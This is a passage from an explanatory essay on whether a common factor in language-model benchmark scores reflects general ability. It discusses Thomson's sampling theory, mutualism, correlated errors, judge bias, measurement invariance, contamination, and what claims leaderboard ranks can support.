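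They also report that abilities estimated from the easy and challenge versions of ARC correlate at 0.99, and that most of their other benchmarks correlate strongly too. They interpret this as evidence that the benchmarks measure similar things. But the largest models in their data have 250 times as many parameters as the smallest, and such a wide range inflates the correlations. Correlating abilities among models of the same size would be a stricter check. Although size is a cause of ability, adjusting for it is useful here because the aim is to find out what else the benchmarks share.

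Release date is harder to interpret than size because it has no effect of its own. The July analysis describes it as a proxy for everything that comes with newer language models, including better training methods, which raise ability, but also more time for benchmark questions to leak into training data. Removing the trend over time removes both. Testing old and new models on freshly written questions would help separate the two effects, because none of the models could have seen the answers.

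Adjusting a score for model size also changes what it measures. Suppose that ability averages 0 for language models with 7 billion parameters and 1 for those with 70 billion. If P has 7 billion parameters and an ability of 0.5, and Q has 70 billion and an ability of 1.2, then Q has the higher unadjusted score, but P is further above the average for its size (0.5 compared with 0.2).

| Language model | Ability | Expected for its size | Adjusted score |
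|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

P has the higher adjusted score, which would interest a developer looking for an efficient way to train language models. Q is still more likely to solve a given problem, so a user who can afford to run either should prefer Q. Similarly, a language model from 2023 may have a high score after adjusting for release date and still be a poor choice in 2026.

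The July author recommends that buyers compare language models released at about the same time. This keeps the models' actual scores while removing most of the trend that makes every benchmark look alike. But it leaves far fewer models, so estimates of the factors become less precise just when the differences between benchmarks matter most.

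## What a rank on the common factor says about ability

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and much of this correlation remains after adjusting for size or release date. People who rank models on the common factor usually also want to conclude that a higher-ranked model has more ability. Truong and Koyejo adopt a strict criterion for this inference from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom. Under this criterion, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, so correlation with the ability is not enough.

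A factor model that fits well cannot show that the criterion holds. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes van Bork and colleagues, who argue that positively correlated scores always support a general factor, "whether or not a general factor underlies the data". Their claim is too strong for a strict one-factor model, which often fits leaderboard data badly, but it is fair for looser models, where the analyst adds narrower factors or residual covariances until the fit is acceptable.

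### Four explanations of the same correlations

Spearman explained the correlations among human test scores by a single cause, which he called mental energy. Later candidates include processing speed, working memory and brain size. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) accept that these play a major role but note that psychologists have not agreed that any one of them is the single cause. For language models, training compute is an obvious candidate, since ability rose with compute in the controlled experiment described in the previous section. But compute is an input to training, so its effect on every benchmark would still have to come through something inside the trained network.

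The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations need no common cause at all. Suppose that language models differ in 1,000 small skills, all equally variable and completely unrelated to one another. Each benchmark draws at random on a share p of these skills, and its score is their sum. Two benchmarks with shares p₁ and p₂ then have about 1,000p₁p₂ skills in common, and their correlation is

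1,000p₁p₂ / √(1,000p₁ × 1,000p₂) = √p₁ × √p₂

This is a product of two loadings, which is exactly the pattern that a single factor produces. The loading of each benchmark is the square root of the share of skills it uses. The running example of science, maths and reading comes out like this:

| Benchmark | Skills used, out of 1,000 | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 902 | 0.95 |
| Maths | 640 | 0.80 |
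| Reading | 360 | 0.60 |

Science and maths share about 578 skills, which gives the familiar correlation of 0.76. Twelve benchmarks that each used 730 skills would correlate at 0.73, the average in Ilić and Gignac's data, and their first component would account for 75 per cent of the variance. But the example contains no general ability. The factor corresponds to the total of all 1,000 skills, so two language models with the same total could be good at quite different things.

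*Measuring mental capacity* fits a modern version of Thomson's theory and concludes that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two give radically different accounts of how the brain works. Tredoux (2025), however, considers Thomson's theory a restatement of Spearman's ideas from another starting point, and points out in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson did not offer it as a description of the mind.

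*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* suggests a possible way to distinguish one common factor from many separate skills. With one factor and no noise, scores on three benchmarks would lie along a line, whereas with many skills they could fall anywhere. This probably would not help much with language models, because although long benchmarks have little noise, each depends heavily on skill specific to it, which would scatter the scores off the line even if a common cause existed.

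Thomson's theory predicts that broad benchmarks should have higher loadings than narrow ones, which can be tested with leaderboard data. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow human tests also load highly. The evidence from language models is mixed. BBH and MMLU-Pro, which cover many tasks and fields, had the highest loadings on version 2 of the Hugging Face leaderboard. In Ilić and Gignac's data, however, a set of only 53 questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics had the highest loading on the general factor (0.96).

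Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, called mutualism, in which skills help one another to grow. They compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with clean water may also have more plants and more fish, because each supports the others, without any single "lake quality" behind them all. Their equation for the growth of a skill xᵢ is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

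Here aᵢ is the skill's growth rate, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from skill j. Setting the growth to zero shows where the skill ends up:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

If twelve skills have unrelated limits, but each unit of one skill adds only 0.074 units to every other, the final levels of any two skills correlate at 0.73. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) note that such equal interactions imply exactly the same covariance matrix as one factor with equal loadings.

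Telling the two apart takes more than one round of testing. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning by the second test, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, while a theory with only a general factor does not. Researchers could run the same analysis on checkpoints saved while a language model trains. They could also add training in one skill and measure how the others change, which is hard to do with people.

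The last option is to treat the factor as a summary and make no causal claim. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) defends this reading of general intelligence as an index. Van der Maas and colleagues' 2017 paper compares it to economic indices, which summarise how companies are doing but do not cause it. Network psychometrics takes a similar approach by linking the scores directly to one another, without a latent variable.

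| Explanation | What the factor score estimates | Expected effect of training one narrow skill |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The amount of one general ability | Only benchmarks that test the skill directly improve |
| Overlapping skills | The total of many separate skills | Every benchmark that draws on the skill improves slightly |
| Mutual support | The level that the skills have reached together | Other skills improve later |
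| Summary | Nothing beyond the scores | No prediction |

### Intelligence or achievement

Even if a common cause exists, it might be how much a language model has learned rather than its ability to deal with something new. Because of this possibility, Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had earlier argued that a test of intelligence must use novel tasks, and that language models may show only "artificial achievement".

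Their main example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman replied that IBM had built Watson for that quiz, and he proposed a harder challenge, a new set of IQ tests written by experts on human intelligence. At the first of two levels, the programmers could supply data and algorithms after seeing the tests. At the second, the computer would have to organise the information itself, using only what the programmers had already built in. Detterman would count only success at the second level as evidence of true intelligence.

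Ilić and Gignac think that language models may have met the second challenge to some extent, since developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. But they also cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which language models generalised poorly and made mistakes that most people would avoid, and they leave the question open. Newer systems may well generalise better, but a factor analysis of their scores would not show this, because the scores would correlate positively even if the models differed only in how much of everything they had studied.

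Telling achievement apart from ability takes problems that nobody could have trained for, such as puzzles with newly invented rules. Achievement may be all that matters to a buyer with routine work, but a rank based on familiar kinds of question is weaker evidence of whether a language model can also handle an unfamiliar problem.

### Language models as test-takers

The usual formulas for standard errors treat test-takers as independent draws from a population, but many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned relatives of one another. Suppose 1,000 language models belong to 100 families of ten, and scores on each benchmark correlate at 0.9 within a family. An estimated correlation between two unrelated benchmarks is then only about as precise as one from 120 independent models. Ilić and Gignac got similar results after removing near-copies, so relatives probably did not create their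 general factor. Relatives can still make loadings look more certain than they are, and they give extra influence to whichever family people fine-tune most.

A model's settings raise the same problem. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) counted a language model at high and at low reasoning effort as two test-takers in the July 2026 analysis described in the previous section. Keeping one row per language model raised the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 90.2 per cent. Such shares are unstable, as that section explained, but an increase this large shows that they can depend heavily on what counts as a test-taker.

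Leaderboards also don't sample language models at random, since developers choose which systems to release. If they release only those with good overall results, the benchmarks will look less related than they are. For example, if scores are normally distributed and two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 among all the systems that developers have trained, they correlate at only 0.40 among the half with the higher averages. This is because a system that is weak on one benchmark gets into that half only if it is strong on the other. Mixing old and new language models makes benchmarks look more related, so the net bias on a real leaderboard is hard to guess.

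Even language models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
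| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on their errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

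Random guessing is a weak baseline for comparison because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so pupils who have never met will often choose the same one. Faulty answer keys also make accurate language models look alike. If two accurate models each miss 10 per cent of the questions, and faulty keys account for 3 of those 10 percentage points, nearly a third of their shared "errors" may be correct answers.

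Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two language models that are each right on 80 per cent of ten-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/9 = 64 per cent of the answers. If they agree on 75 per cent, their similarity is 0.30. Goel and colleagues divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

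Two models can have a similarity above zero without violating the assumptions of item response theory, because the chance level ignores differences in difficulty between questions. If both models get 98 per cent of the easier half of the questions right and 62 per cent of the harder half, and their answers are otherwise unrelated, their similarity is 0.10. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend they saw.

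Shared mistakes affect rankings because they affect which questions count as difficult. A question may look hard only because today's language models learned the same misconception from similar data. A system trained differently could answer it easily, and the difficulty estimated from the other models would then be wrong for that system.

### Measurement invariance

A ranking across different groups of language models assumes measurement invariance, meaning that a benchmark relates to ability in the same way in every group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives William Meredith's formal definition from 1993:

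F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

To compare ability across groups, the distribution of scores at any given ability must be the same in every group. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. It allows one group to score higher than another at the same ability, which is enough to distort a ranking. Suppose that a family of language models scores half a standard deviation higher in science than other models of equal ability because the prompt happens to suit it. In the running example, this would raise the family's factor scores by 0.39, more than their standard error of 0.28. The same advantage in reading would raise them by only 0.04.

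Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested invariance across languages. They gave about 100 language models two translated benchmarks, school maths problems in 11 languages and a version of MMLU in seven, and fitted item response curves separately for each language. The difficulties of the maths items correlated at about 0.5 between pairs of languages, but the slopes correlated at only about 0.1. An item that separates strong from weak models in English may therefore separate them poorly in Swahili.

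Dhar and colleagues also looked for items whose difficulty shifted from English by more than the general difficulty of the language would explain. They found significant shifts in 48 per cent of the maths items they tested and 32 per cent of the MMLU items. The average shift in maths was 1.14 logits, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of a correct answer to 76 per cent or lower it to 24 per cent.

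The same language models took every translation, so the study compares versions of a test rather than groups of test-takers. It included only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. An analyst could test whether benchmarks work the same way for different model families, or with reasoning switched on and off, by fitting one set of loadings and averages to both groups and checking whether separate sets fit better. Until someone has done this for a leaderboard, small differences between families are hard to interpret.

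### What factor analysis doesn't filter out

Factor analysis cannot show whether the common factor measures ability. Leaked questions, a familiar prompt format and training aimed at benchmarks also become part of it if they raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

Suppose every standardised benchmark score has a loading of 0.8 on ability and 0.4 on exposure to leaked questions, and that ability and exposure are uncorrelated. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. A single factor with a loading of 0.89 on each benchmark fits these correlations perfectly, but a fifth of its variance comes from exposure. A language model with one standard deviation more exposure than an equally able model scores 0.45 standard deviations higher on the factor. Adding benchmarks of the same kind would only measure this mixture of ability and exposure more precisely.

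A leak that affects a single benchmark mostly ends up in that benchmark's unique variance, but how well this protects the factor score depends on the benchmark's weight. In the running example, a leak that raises one language model's benchmark score by a standard deviation raises its factor score by 0.07 if the benchmark is reading and by 0.77 if it is science.

Zhu cites a related study of a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of language models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year. Contamination may therefore distort estimates of progress more than it distorts rankings. The check only compares results with and without the flagged benchmarks, so it cannot detect exposure common to all the benchmarks.

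Evaluation settings can have the same effect. *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka, 2025) reports that much of the variability in rankings comes from hidden implementation choices, and that minor changes to these choices can alter the order. The software that runs a leaderboard often handles many benchmarks in similar ways. If it fails to read one language model's style of answer, that language model loses points on all of them, and the loss looks like low general ability. Running each benchmark with several prompts and answer formats would expose the problem.

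Training aimed at benchmarks is harder to classify. A model trained on maths problems may learn methods that carry over to other maths, or it may learn only what benchmark questions look like. Testing it on new questions in an unfamiliar format can show which has happened.

### Four claims a rank could support

Federiakin follows the standards of educational testing, in which evidence of validity supports particular claims about test-takers rather than the test in general. Test developers must rule out other explanations for each claim they want to make. A rank on the common factor could support claims of very different strength.

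The most modest interpretation of a higher rank is that one language model did better than another on this set of benchmarks. This requires correct marking, the same settings for every model and a margin larger than the sampling error. It doesn't require a latent variable. The case for this interpretation is strong where one organisation ran all the tests, because chance has little effect on scores from long benchmarks. The best objection is that a factor score is an odd way to express the result, because it can disagree with the average. In the earlier example, language model G had the higher average but H had the higher factor score, so H's higher rank would be misleading if all three benchmarks mattered equally.

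A rank could also predict the order on similar benchmarks. Testing this requires benchmarks that played no part in the ranking, preferably ones written after the language models' release. In Zhu's data, the average of the other benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variance in held-out benchmarks that imitate paid work. If scores are normally distributed, the language model with the higher average would also do better on the held-out benchmark in about 84 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. The figure is 74 per cent for two language models half a standard deviation apart on the average, and 55 per cent for two a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

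Dhar and colleagues add some support. They used the Rasch model to choose half the items in one language, then used those items to rank language models left out of the fitting. The median rank correlation with full scores in another language was 0.95 for maths and 0.88 for MMLU, so the ranking was much more consistent across languages than the slopes were.

The main argument against this claim is that "similar" has no clear boundary. A skill such as mathematical reasoning applies in endlessly many situations, so, as Federiakin points out, even an enormous benchmark can leave out something important. Held-out benchmarks from the same leaderboard may also have the same format and the same leaks as the rest. The prediction is therefore well supported for benchmarks much like those already in the table, and less certain the more a new test differs from them.

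Many readers of leaderboards care most about usefulness in real work. Showing that a higher rank predicts it requires outcomes from outside the benchmarks, such as how often clients accept a language model's work without corrections, or how long a job takes with its help. Ideally, an employer would assign language models to comparable jobs at random and check whether the higher-ranked ones did better. The best argument that rank predicts usefulness is that, in Zhu's data, the benchmarks that imitate paid work correlate with academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. If the imitations are good, higher-ranked models should also be more useful in real work.

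Zhu points out that both of the study's tests use only leaderboard data, so they don't show how well models perform on real professional tasks. Benchmarks tend to leave out the unclear instructions, unfamiliar tools and colleagues that real work involves. A job may also depend on a skill that the factor model treats as unique to one benchmark. The claim is plausible for large gaps in rank, but a buyer choosing between two models with adjacent ranks would learn more from trying both on their own tasks.

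Such a trial needs careful grading, because a language model acting as judge can overrate another that makes the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had language models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51 per cent to 41. Kim and colleagues also found that judges inflate the scores of less accurate language models, especially related ones, by accepting mistakes the judges would make themselves. Grading by humans or against known correct answers avoids this particular bias.

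The most ambitious claim is that a model with a higher rank has more of a general capacity. By Borsboom's criterion, supporters of this claim would have to show that the capacity exists and causes the scores. They would need evidence that it affects performance on tasks nobody had trained for, loadings that hold across families of language models, and experiments that separate a common cause from overlapping or mutually supporting skills. They can point to positive correlations across very different tasks, and to the controlled experiment in which more compute raised ability with the training data held fixed.

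The common factor may not reflect a single general ability, because Thomson's unrelated skills, van der Maas and colleagues' mutually supporting skills, and widespread leaks of test questions into training data can all produce the same correlations. More compute could raise scores by improving many separate skills at once. After a century of research, psychologists still disagree about what the general factor in people's test scores is. Research on language models could move faster, because developers can retrain a model with one change and test it again, which nobody can do with a person.
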